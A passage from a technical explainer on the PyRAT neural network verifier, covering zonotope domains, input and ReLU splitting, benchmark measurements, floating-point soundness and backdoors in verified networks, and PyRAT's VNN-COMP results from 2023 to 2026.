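r₂ ≥ 0, that is, 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.5ε₄ ≥ 0.

With a multiplier of 1 on each constraint, all the noise symbols cancel and the lower bound rises to 0, the true minimum. Multipliers of 0.5 give a bound of −0.5. Multipliers of 2 give −3, which is still correct but looser than the bound without constraints.

The upper bound stays at 3. Setting ε₁ = ε₃ = ε₄ = 1 and ε₂ = 0 makes r₁ and r₂ both 1.5 and satisfies every inequality, so y ≤ 2.75 remains undecided. The inequalities bound a ReLU's output from below, so they help with an upper bound only where the network subtracts that output. For x − ReLU(x) with x in [−2, 2], the true maximum is 0. Boxes give an upper bound of 2 and a plain zonotope gives 1, but adding the inequality ReLU(x) ≥ x gives the exact bound.

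### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope represents the graph of a ReLU exactly. Besides the usual noise symbols, it has binary symbols, which can only be −1 or 1, and equations that link the two kinds. Fixing the values of the binary symbols gives an ordinary constrained zonotope, so a hybrid zonotope with m binary symbols is a union of up to 2ᵐ constrained zonotopes. For a ReLU, the binary symbol selects either the flat or the rising part of the graph.

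This description stays compact even though the number of combinations grows exponentially. In PyRAT, a layer of d ReLUs adds 4d continuous symbols, d binary symbols and 3d equations. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) also uses one binary variable per neuron, so the representation grows linearly with the size of the network. Users can also build it once and reuse it for several input sets.

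Computing a bound is still difficult, because PyRAT has to find the best of all the combinations. This is a mixed-integer linear program, which PyRAT passes to an external solver. The example has two binary symbols and four combinations, so an exact solver would find the range [0, 2] and prove the property at once. With several hundred unstable units, the solver has to solve much the same problem as the mixed-integer verifiers that preceded PyRAT.

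### Splitting the inputs

PyRAT's other remedy is branch and bound. For inputs, the procedure keeps a list of boxes that still need an answer, which at first contains only the original input box. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a box from the list and analyse it.
2. If the property is false there, stop and return "False", since a counterexample in part of the input set is also one for the whole.
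3. If the result is undecided, choose one input, cut its interval into k equal parts and add the k new boxes to the list.
4. When the list is empty, return "True".

Smaller boxes have tighter bounds, but a poor choice of input in the third step can waste thousands of analyses. PyRAT chooses with ReCIPH (Relational Coefficients for Input Partitioning Heuristic), which researchers from CEA-List and Inria presented at a 2022 workshop in *ReCIPH*. It exploits information that the failed analysis has already produced: a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the output in terms of the inputs. If input i ranges over [lᵢ, uᵢ] and has coefficients pᵢ and qᵢ in these two bounds, its score is

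(uᵢ − lᵢ) × |pᵢ + qᵢ| / 2,

and PyRAT splits the input with the highest score. An input scores highly if it has a wide range and a strong influence on the output. When a property requires several output conditions at once, the heuristic averages the scores. When one of several conditions would suffice, it uses only the output that is closest to meeting its condition.

In the example, y has the same coefficients in both bounds, 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Both inputs have width 2, so x₁ scores 2 and x₂ scores 0. PyRAT splits x₁ at 0:

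- For x₁ in [0, 1], both ReLU inputs lie in [−1, 2]. The slope a is then 2/3, and the zonotope gives y = (4/3)x₁ + 2/3 + (1/3)ε₃ + (1/3)ε₄, which is at most 8/3.
- For x₁ in [−1, 0], both lie in [−2, 1], the slope is 1/3, and y = (2/3)x₁ + 2/3 + (1/3)ε₃ + (1/3)ε₄, which is at most 4/3.

Both bounds are below 2.75, so PyRAT proves the property in three analyses, including the first. Splitting x₂ would have worked too, with a bound of 8/3 in each half. The choice would matter for the stricter property y ≤ 2.5, where splitting x₁ settles one half at once and splitting x₂ settles neither.

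In *Over-Approximating Neural Networks for Verification, Robustness, and Explainability*, Durand (2025) compared three splitting heuristics on real networks: splitting the widest input, ReCIPH, and gradient smear, an older method that estimates each input's influence from the network's gradients. The table gives the number of analyses PyRAT needed to prove ACAS Xu properties with each heuristic. These runs used PyRAT's version of DeepPoly, a domain that bounds each ReLU between two lines that may have different slopes.

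| Property | Networks | Widest input | ReCIPH | Gradient smear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 68,467 | 15,289 | 16,521 |
| 3 | 42 | 319,306 | 16,140 | 209,924 |
| 4 | 42 | 25,906 | 1,828 | 2,206 |
| 5 | 1 | 142,637 | 7,023 | 29,169 |
| 9 | 1 | 3,055 | 2,395 | 3,877 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,331 | 335 | 217 |

ReCIPH needed about a twentieth of the analyses on properties 3 and 5, but about four-fifths on property 9. Gradient smear did better on property 10, but it needs an extra backward pass through the network for every split. On one network, these passes took 39 of the 51 seconds, whereas ReCIPH's scores took almost no time to compute. Durand left out most false properties, for which a direct search for counterexamples usually works better than splitting.

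The heuristic doesn't depend on ReLU. On a sigmoid network for detecting failed mooring lines on offshore platforms, it cut the number of analyses from 1,613 to 23 for one true property and from about 1.4 million to 1,855 for one false property.

### Splitting the ReLUs

PyRAT's second form of branch and bound splits on the sign of a ReLU's input instead of splitting the input box. It selects an unstable unit and analyses the network twice, once assuming the unit's input is at most zero and once assuming it is at least zero. The unit is stable in both cases, so it no longer causes any error. PyRAT adds the assumed sign to the constrained zonotope as another inequality. If a case remains undecided, PyRAT splits on another unit.

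To choose a unit, PyRAT computes

γ = (δ₊ + δ₋) × α.

Here α measures how strongly the unit influences the output. With zonotopes, PyRAT takes α from the coefficient of the noise symbol that the unit introduced. The terms δ₊ and δ₋ estimate how much the unit would change if it were fixed as positive or as negative. The score γ is quick to compute but incomplete, as Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge. Fixing one ReLU can also make later ones stable, and the new inequality can tighten the bounds on others, but γ includes neither effect.

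In the example, the symbols ε₃ and ε₄ both have coefficient 0.5 and the two units tie. Starting with r₁, PyRAT needs five analyses:

| Assumption | Form of y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | r₁ + r₂ | 3 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | r₂ | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ + x₂ + r₂ | 3 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2x₁ | 2 |

Input splitting needed only three analyses. But if the property were y ≤ 2, which is true with no margin, ReLU splitting would still prove it with the same five analyses, while input splitting would never finish. Every box around the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, however small, contains points on both sides of x₁ = x₂, so the second ReLU stays unstable and the upper bound stays slightly above 2. This is why PyRAT is complete for ReLU networks only when it splits on ReLUs. After finitely many of these splits, no unstable ReLU remains and every case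 is linear.

Completeness also depends on the added inequalities. Some combinations of signs are contradictory, so no input produces them. A verifier that ignored the signs might report a violation there or get stuck. In a constrained zonotope, contradictory inequalities allow the multipliers to raise the lower bound without limit, so PyRAT can rule out the case.

According to *Learning to Split* (2025), a verifier usually doesn't have to try every combination of signs, because splitting some ReLUs tightens the bounds and makes others stable, so those need no split. The verifier also closes a whole branch as soon as its bounds prove the property, as happened after the second analysis in the table.

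Splitting a curved activation function, such as a sigmoid, improves the bounds but never makes the network linear, because the function remains curved on both sides of any cut. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that splitting on activations cannot give a complete method for sigmoid or tanh networks, and notes that input splitting works with any activation function.

### Measurements on four benchmarks

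Lemesle and colleagues compared these methods on four sets of problems, using a single processor thread, with a GPU for the largest set:

- The mooring-line network has 7 inputs, 5 outputs and three hidden layers of 25 ReLUs. It comes with four functional properties that cover large input ranges.
- LinearizeNN, from VNN-COMP 2024, has 60 properties of networks with 4 inputs that approximate controllers. The time limit was 60 seconds per property.
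- ACAS Xu, as used in the same competition, has 186 properties of networks with 5 inputs, and the limit was 116 seconds.
- The CIFAR-100 set asks for local robustness on 100 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, which means 3,072 inputs. The network has 2.5 million parameters, and the limit was 100 seconds.

Each cell gives the number of properties proved, falsified and left undecided.

| Method | Mooring lines | LinearizeNN | ACAS Xu | CIFAR-100 |
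|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, one pass | 0 / 0 / 4 | 3 / 0 / 57 | 4 / 13 / 169 | 0 / 12 / 88 |
| Constrained zonotopes, one pass | 0 / 0 / 4 | 10 / 0 / 50 | 42 / 13 / 131 | 8 / 12 / 80 |
| Zonotopes, input splitting | 4 / 0 / 0 | 58 / 2 / 0 | 133 / 45 / 8 | – |
| Constrained zonotopes, input splitting | 4 / 0 / 0 | 58 / 2 / 0 | 138 / 47 / 1 | 8 / 12 / 80 |
| Constrained zonotopes, ReLU splitting | 4 / 0 / 0 | 19 / 0 / 41 | 83 / 42 / 61 | 32 / 12 / 56 |
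| Hybrid zonotopes | 4 / 0 / 0 | 11 / 0 / 49 | 22 / 14 / 150 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

On the mooring-line network, a single pass failed because between 60% and 100% of the ReLUs were unstable. Plain zonotopes with input splitting then proved all four properties in 94.88 seconds, using 14,124 analyses of about 0.007 seconds each. Constrained zonotopes with ReLU splitting took almost the same time, 95.25 seconds, but used only 2,300 analyses of about 0.04 seconds each. Constrained zonotopes with input splitting used 4,576 analyses and took the longest, at 140.49 seconds. Hybrid zonotopes took only 6.28 seconds, most of it in the commercial solver Gurobi. With at most 75 binary choices, the exact problem was still small enough for the solver.

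That advantage disappeared on the larger networks. On LinearizeNN, which has up to 500 unstable ReLUs, hybrid zonotopes proved only one more property than a single pass with constrained zonotopes and took about 60 times as long. On ACAS Xu, they proved 20 fewer properties than the single pass.

Input splitting decided every LinearizeNN property, taking 123 seconds in total with plain zonotopes and 192 with constrained ones. On ACAS Xu, constrained zonotopes were faster, taking 2,921 seconds against 3,377 for plain ones. Lemesle and colleagues attribute this to the greater precision of constrained zonotopes, which helps on properties that take longer to prove. The totals also include time spent on failures. If the eight properties that plain zonotopes left undecided all ran to the time limit, they account for 928 seconds, more than the 456-second difference between the totals. Constrained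 zonotopes therefore gained their advantage by deciding seven more properties, rather than by being faster on the rest.

CIFAR-100 gave the opposite result. Input splitting ran for 8,216 seconds and proved no more than the 8 properties that a single pass had. ReLU splitting raised the number of proved properties to 32 in less time. The search for adversarial attacks had already found all 12 counterexamples, and 56 properties remained undecided.

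### Why the number of inputs decides between them

Halving each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs once produces 2⁵ = 32 boxes. Halving each of a CIFAR-100 image's 3,072 colour values once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, and halving only one barely changes the output bounds because thousands of others still vary. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) gives this as its reason for splitting only on ReLUs.

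When a network has few inputs, splitting the range of one input has a large effect. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* explains that a smaller input box tightens the bounds at every layer, while splitting a ReLU may not tighten those of earlier layers. One cut on an ACAS Xu input can stabilise many of the 300 ReLUs, so it makes sense to divide the 5 input intervals rather than hundreds of units. Splitting ReLUs is better suited to images, which have many inputs. A ReLU usually depends on many of them, so fixing its sign cuts the input set at an angle, across many dimensions at once. The mooring-line network had 7 inputs and between 45 and 75 unstable ReLUs, few enough of each that either method was feasible.

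The four benchmarks don't show that the number of inputs is the cause, since the CIFAR-100 network is also much larger than the others. The cGAN benchmark, which Durand describes, separates the two factors. Its image generators have up to 68 million parameters, but the property varies only 5 inputs. PyRAT handled it with input splitting in the 2024 competition and matched α,β-CROWN. Robustness of an image classifier to rotation can also be expressed with few varying inputs, if the network is enlarged to rotate the image first and takes the angle as its input. The number of quantities the property allows to vary is what matters, and engineers can sometimes reduce it by describing the variation differently.

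Some recent methods combine the two kinds of cut. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, split the input space along arbitrary hyperplanes instead of one input at a time. In the two-input example, cutting along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 fixes the sign of the first ReLU exactly. The order in which a verifier visits subproblems makes no difference to a proof, which has to settle every case, but it can determine how soon the verifier reaches a counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) replaces the usual breadth-first order with a more selective one.

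### How α,β-CROWN bounds and splits

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that PyRAT trails on large inputs, starts from nearly the same geometry. It uses the same upper line for an unstable ReLU, ax + b. Its lower line is αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. PyRAT passes a shape forward through the network, whereas α,β-CROWN starts from the output and substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has a linear bound in terms of the inputs. Durand points out the trade-off: zonotopes avoid the repeated backward passes but have to carry a new noise symbol for every unstable ReLU.

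In the example, α = 0 gives r₁ ≥ 0 and r₂ ≥ 0, and hence y ≥ 0. The upper lines give y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3. PyRAT gets exactly these bounds from a constrained zonotope, because tuning its multipliers and tuning α are two ways of searching the same triangle for the best bound. The line αx is a weighted mix of the inequalities y ≥ x and y ≥ 0, with weights α and 1 − α.

The β in the name is a multiplier used to handle splits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed in *Beta-CROWN* that earlier methods of this kind could not account for an assumed sign on another ReLU. Their solution is similar to PyRAT's. They give each assumed sign a multiplier β ≥ 0, and the bound is valid for any such β. In the last case of the ReLU-splitting table, y equals 2x₁, and ignoring the assumed signs gives a lower bound of −2. In either tool, multipliers of 1 on x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 raise this bound to 0.

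The two tools differ more in the steps around this calculation. Wang and colleagues also tune the bounds of the intermediate layers together with the final one, which can give tighter bounds than a linear program that keeps the intermediate bounds fixed. They designed the method for GPUs and found it up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a linear programming solver. They tested two strategies for choosing which ReLU to split. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound, much as PyRAT's γ does. Filtered Smart Branching takes the best few candidates from that estimate, computes actual bounds for each and picks the best. This takes more computation per split but corrects some of the estimate's mistakes.

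Lemesle and colleagues see PyRAT's main weakness here. They found that it falls behind on problems with large input spaces, such as CIFAR-100. They plan to improve its ReLU heuristics and to extend splitting to curved activation functions, which α,β-CROWN can already split. They found that PyRAT keeps up on small input spaces, and credit this to zonotopes that take little compute and a well-tuned input split. Durand notes that α,β-CROWN has used an input heuristic similar to ReCIPH since September 2022.

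The tools share a limit that better choices of which ReLU to split cannot remove. Any method that encloses each ReLU separately in its triangle misses relations between units, so even with perfect multipliers it leaves a gap that it can close only by splitting further. α,β-CROWN therefore adds cutting planes, extra inequalities that tighten the bounds further than separate triangles can. According to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, it also switches to mixed-integer programming for smaller networks, the range where PyRAT's hybrid zonotopes did best. Their 2025 addition, Clip-and-Verify, discards parts of a subproblem that bounds have already settled. On one class of control problems, it cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half.

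## What a PyRAT verdict guarantees

PyRAT ends every analysis with one of four answers.

| Answer | When PyRAT gives it | What follows for the property |
|---|---|---|
| True | The computed bounds satisfy the property on the whole input set, or on every part of it after splitting | It holds for every input in the set |
| False | PyRAT has an input that violates the property, and returns it | It fails |
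| Unknown | The analysis has finished, but the bounds are too loose | Nothing |
| Timeout | The time limit has expired | Nothing |

An undecided property may still be true, and a more precise domain, another kind of splitting or more time may settle it. In the CIFAR-100 test, for example, PyRAT's best method left 56 of the 100 images undecided, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere from 32% to 88%.

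"False" is the easiest answer to check, because anyone can run the network on the returned input. PyRAT looks for such inputs with random points and adversarial attacks. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the input set and takes small steps in the direction that most reduces the correct class's lead. Whenever a step leaves the set, the attack moves the point back inside. A failed search doesn't prove that the property holds, but PyRAT can split the input set into smaller boxes and try again. Lemesle and colleagues explain that smaller boxes allow further searches and give tighter bounds, which may show that a whole box violates the property.

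Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a counterexample very close to the boundary may violate a property when one program runs the network and satisfy it when another does. It is therefore worth rerunning a counterexample in the software that will run the network in service.

### Soundness and completeness

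The argument for trusting "True" has two conditions. Write γ(A) for the set of points that an abstract shape A contains. The starting shape A₀ must contain the input set, X ⊆ γ(A₀), and each layer Nⱼ must have an abstract version Nⱼ♯ that never loses a possible value:

Nⱼ(γ(A)) ⊆ γ(Nⱼ♯(A)) for every shape A.

Applying the second condition layer by layer gives N(X) ⊆ γ(A_L), where A_L is the final shape. PyRAT can therefore safely compare γ(A_L), rather than N(X), with Y. The argument still holds when PyRAT splits X, because the parts together cover X.

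Classical abstract interpretation also requires the shapes to form a particular ordered structure, which zonotopes lack. Lemesle and colleagues point out that the method still works as long as every operation has a safe abstraction. PyRAT's guarantee therefore depends on the safety of these abstractions, and one wrong formula for one type of layer would be enough for it to "prove" a false property.

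The narrower completeness claim covers only ReLU networks, and only if PyRAT splits on the ReLUs and has unlimited time. It also assumes exact arithmetic. If PyRAT rounds its bounds outwards, it can fail to decide a property that holds with no margin, even after every ReLU has a fixed sign.

### Rounding in the verifier

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits, and round after each operation. In the 32-bit format that most networks use, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) distinguishes rounding errors in the verifier's own calculations from those in the deployed network's, either of which can undermine a proof.

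PyRAT accounts for rounding errors in its own calculations. It encloses the exact result of each operation between two floating-point numbers, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. This makes the bounds slightly wider, but they still contain every value the network would produce in exact arithmetic.

This mode works only on a CPU, and users can switch it off to save time. On a GPU, PyRAT cannot change the rounding mode, so a computed bound may fall slightly inside the true one. The strongest guarantee is therefore available for small networks but not for large image networks, which need a GPU. PyRAT produced its CIFAR-100 proofs, for example, on a GPU. In its description for the 2026 competition, the PyRAT team still limits floating-point soundness to the CPU.

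Hybrid zonotopes raise a separate concern because PyRAT passes their final calculation to a mixed-integer solver. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, note that such solvers typically work in floating point and make their own numerical errors.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Even in its CPU mode, PyRAT proves a claim about a network that computes with real numbers. The deployed network rounds its results, and researchers have shown that this difference can invalidate a proof.

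Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, found the permitted variation that came closest to changing the network's answer, and altered it by tiny random amounts. Rounding errors then made the running network misclassify images that MIPVerify had ruled out as counterexamples.

MIPVerify aims for exact answers, so its proofs can leave almost no margin. A method with looser bounds can also issue false certificates. Murray tested a certifier that bounds how fast a network's outputs can change and compares the result with the winning class's lead. The certifier computes with exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified its code, but it still issued false certificates for three image networks. This happened only for input changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in size,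 far too small to matter in practice. At the usual bounds on input changes, a search found no counterexample for any certified test image.

The result changed when Murray altered a digit classifier's weights to add one million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancel it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in 32-bit arithmetic the rounding errors remain after the cancellation. The network kept an accuracy of 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those had counterexamples. In two other networks altered the same way, at least 204 and 370 certified images had counterexamples.

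Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used the effect to build a backdoor. They gave a network a unit that computes a sum such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. The result switches the network's predictions. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Other switches depend on the order in which the software adds numbers. With the same library on a GPU, one network scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

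Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations, all of which missed the precision switch and the hardest of the order switches. They did not test PyRAT, but they did test DeepZ, the zonotope verifier from which PyRAT takes its ReLU formula. DeepZ detected a switch that several other verifiers missed, which the researchers attributed to luck, because its wider intervals may have happened to cover the deployed network's output.

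They also proved that with outward rounding, the verifier's bounds cover the deployed network's output too if the network always adds in one fixed order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules. If the order varies or the verifier doesn't know it, the bounds can fail to contain that output. The result holds for intervals and for the kind of zonotope that DeepZ uses.

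PyRAT has no general way to meet this condition. It reads ONNX files, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that these lack the necessary implementation details. PyRAT also merges layers and rewrites max-pooling before the analysis, which preserves the network's function over the real numbers but changes the sequence of roundings. Murray's results suggest that the gap rarely matters for an ordinary network if it comes from a trusted source and its property holds with some margin. If the supplier is untrusted, "True" does not rule out a backdoor of this kind.

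Some verifiers can close the gap by accounting for the deployed network's rounding, but they then verify fewer inputs. When GPUPoly, a GPU verifier from the ERAN toolkit, did this on one CIFAR-10 network, Murray found that the share of images both verified and correctly classified fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, even with a lenient count of the 32-bit errors. With Murray's own method, the share fell from 35.95% to 27.52%, but his implementation handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

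Another option is to verify the C code that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tried eight software verifiers on 912 examples with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the examples and a wrong one on 3%.

In networks compressed to 8-bit integers, most of the multiplication involves no rounding. Lemesle and colleagues report that PyRAT accounts for the error of the remaining floating-point operations, so its verdicts on these networks hold for the network as it runs in floating point.

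### A test with hidden counterexamples

A verifier can also contain bugs unrelated to rounding. Comparing tools often fails to reveal them, because on hard problems one tool may report a proof that no other tool can confirm or refute. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that it had verified every property of a set of vision transformers, but this result later turned out to be unsound.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench*, a benchmark of properties they knew to be false. For each property, they took a random input and chose a counterexample near a corner of the permitted box, changing every coordinate by at least 98% of the bound. They then trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin and to withstand attacks everywhere else in the box. These goals conflict, and training converged only when each step also used up to 300 attacks from earlier rounds.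 Finally, they discarded every counterexample that stronger attacks could find.

The benchmark has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, plus 260 ordinary properties that keep developers from assuming that every property is false. Each verifier had 100 seconds per property. Three tools "proved" false properties:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, which replaces each window of values with its mean. Both rely on a library called auto_LiRPA, which wrongly assumed that neighbouring windows never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers have since fixed the bug.
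- The 2023 version of Marabou failed on tanh networks and vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to the solver Gurobi, but the cause remains unknown.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims. Lemesle and colleagues cite this as evidence of PyRAT's correctness, but the evidence is limited. On the networks it supported, which excluded the two vision transformers, PyRAT found none of the 186 hidden counterexamples and left all 186 properties undecided. A tool that always answered "Unknown" would have done equally well on them. PyRAT did prove some of the ordinary properties, including 25% of those on the simplest convolutional networks, where Marabou 2024 proved 45%. But it proved none on the average-pooling networks, which exposed the bug in auto_LiRPA, so the absence of false claims there is weak evidence of correctness.

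The test could also miss subtler mistakes. Zhou and colleagues planted bugs in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large an error had to be before the benchmark caught it. Depending on the network, a bug had to shrink the tool's bounds by 26% to 50%, or make it skip 38% to 45% of the subproblems.

### Who checks the verifier

PyRAT is closed source, so outsiders can test it but cannot inspect its formulas. It can save a record of how it split a problem, but it does not produce a proof that another program could check.

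Some verifiers do. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a method that records a tree of cases, with evidence at each leaf that no counterexample exists there. In the two-input example, one leaf would be the case x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, where y = x₁ + x₂. The checker only has to add x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1, which gives y ≤ 2, to confirm that y cannot exceed 2.75. It also compares the root of the tree with the original question and checks every fact the verifier derived. If numerical errors have made the proof false, the check fails at a leaf and the user gets a warning.

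PyRAT already computes multipliers that could serve as evidence. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound on a constrained zonotope, so a small program could use them to recompute the bound exactly. A full proof would also have to show that the shape computed for each layer contains all of that layer's outputs.

Proofs take time and memory. The proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of units. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) write in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that verifiers also have to switch off some optimisations while recording the tree, and that proof-producing tools cannot yet handle methods that first replace the network with a smaller approximation. They propose a separate proof for the replacement step but have not yet implemented it. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove unnecessary facts from the proofs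 in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*. Their best algorithm makes proofs 37% to 82% smaller and adds 7% to 20% to the verification time.

Instead of proving each verdict correct, a developer can also prove the verifier correct once. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for the part of the VeRAPAk verifier that splits the input set, using a model of the algorithm in the verification language Dafny. *TorchLean* (2026) goes further and defines the network, its execution and the bound calculations inside the proof assistant Lean. Neither approach removes the need to model the deployed network's rounding, since the certifier that Murray refuted was itself formally verified.

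Because PyRAT's verdict comes without a proof, a user may want to check it with a second verifier, and CAISAR makes it easy to send the same property to several. If one tool answers "True" and another returns a valid counterexample, the first is wrong. Agreement is stronger evidence when the tools share little code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT "proved" some of the same false properties because they shared a library, whereas PyRAT has its own implementation of its abstract domains. A second verifier doesn't help if it times out, and comparing verdicts cannot reveal a translation error in CAISAR that affects every query in the same way. Comparison also would not expose the backdoors that Szász and colleagues built, since every verifier they tried missed at least two of them.

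## PyRAT in the verification competition, 2023 to 2026

Researchers have run VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, every year since 2020. PyRAT finished second once and third three times in the four editions from 2023 to 2026, all of which α,β-CROWN won.

### Rules and scoring

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as local robustness checks of one classifier on 200 images. The people who propose a benchmark also set its time limits, which should add up to no more than six hours. Most instances get between 20 seconds and a few minutes.

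The organisers run all the tools themselves, on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Each team chooses between a CPU machine, with 64 virtual cores and 256 gigabytes of memory, and a machine with a graphics card (GPU). In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used a GPU machine with 32 virtual cores, 128 gigabytes of memory and a further 24 gigabytes on the graphics card.

A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, loses 150 for each wrong one, and gets nothing for a timeout, a crash or "unknown". Guessing therefore raises its score on average only if it guesses right more than 15 times in 16. In 2023 the organisers dropped the bonus for fast answers, so a correct answer earns the same points whenever it arrives within the time limit.

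The organisers then compare each tool with the best one on the same benchmark:

benchmark score = 100 × (the tool's points) / (the most points any tool earned).

A negative total counts as zero, and the final score is the sum over all benchmarks. Every benchmark therefore has the same weight, however many instances it contains. In 2026, solving one more instance was worth 8.3 points on cersyve, a set of 12 control problems, and 0.09 points on safeNLP, a set of 1,080 sentence-classification problems.

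Since 2024, the participating teams have voted on the benchmarks. Those with votes from at least half of the teams form the regular track, and the others with at least one vote form the extended track. The organisers score both tracks but base the published rankings on the regular track.

### Four years of results

| Year | PyRAT's place | Machine | Ahead of PyRAT | Next behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
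| 2023 | 3rd of 7 | CPU | α,β-CROWN, Marabou | NeuralSAT |
| 2024 | 2nd of 8 | CPU | α,β-CROWN | Marabou |
| 2025 | 3rd of 7 | CPU | α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT | CORA |
| 2026 | 3rd of 13 | GPU | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck | NeuralSAT |

In 2023, PyRAT's team entered eight benchmarks: ACAS Xu, image generators (cGAN), aircraft maintenance (Collins RUL), distribution shift, computer systems (NN4Sys), two-level lattice networks, traffic signs and the large image classifier VGGNet16 (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023, *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*). By 2025 the team was entering every benchmark.

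The other tools' places changed a great deal. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), ranks NeuralSAT last of eight, but NeuralSAT came second a year later. Marabou finished one place ahead of PyRAT in 2023 and one behind in 2024, and did not compete in 2025 or 2026. PyRAT's drop from second to third in 2025 therefore reflects NeuralSAT's rise at least as much as any change in PyRAT.

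The next table gives the leading tools' results in the regular track for 2025 and 2026. The highest possible score was 1,600 in 2025, when the track had 16 benchmarks, and 2,400 in 2026, when it had 24.

| Year | Tool | Score | Solved | Proved true | Proved false | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| 2025 | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
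| 2025 | PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 2026 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 2026 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

PyRAT would have come second in 2025 if both tracks had counted toward the ranking. The per-benchmark scores in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* add up to 507 points for PyRAT in the extended track and 127 for NeuralSAT, which is more than enough to reverse their order. But NeuralSAT has results on only two of the nine extended benchmarks, and its team might have entered more if the extended track had affected its ranking.

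PyRAT clearly improved from 2025 to 2026 on the sixteen benchmarks in the 2025 regular track, where its score rose from 1,228 to 1,427 out of 1,600. Its share of the possible points across the whole track hardly changed, at 77% in 2025 and 76% in 2026, because it scored only 386 out of 800 on the eight benchmarks that joined in 2026. Seven of those eight had been in the extended track the year before. The comparison between years is rough, because the organisers use new instances each year and some benchmarks had changed.

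The move to a GPU machine probably explains part of the improvement, but the PyRAT team also had a year to improve the software. PyRAT took 76 seconds to prove one ACAS Xu property in 2025, including about 6 seconds of startup, and 2 seconds in 2026, excluding startup. The largest gain was on NN4Sys, a set of networks for tasks such as looking up database entries, where PyRAT solved 40 of 194 instances in 2025 and 163 in 2026.

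PyRAT finished third in 2026 because NeuralSAT was penalized for errors. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances, but the penalties for 86 errors made its total on the benchmark negative, so its benchmark score was 0. If it had timed out on those 86 instances instead, it would have scored 89 there and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT. The published error count combines wrong verdicts with missing or invalid counterexamples, so it does not show which kind these 86 were.

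Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was a new tool that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, including zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and the adjustable lower lines of α,β-CROWN, with its own branch and bound for GPUs. It had no errors and solved 429 more instances than PyRAT, which CEA had been developing since 2019.

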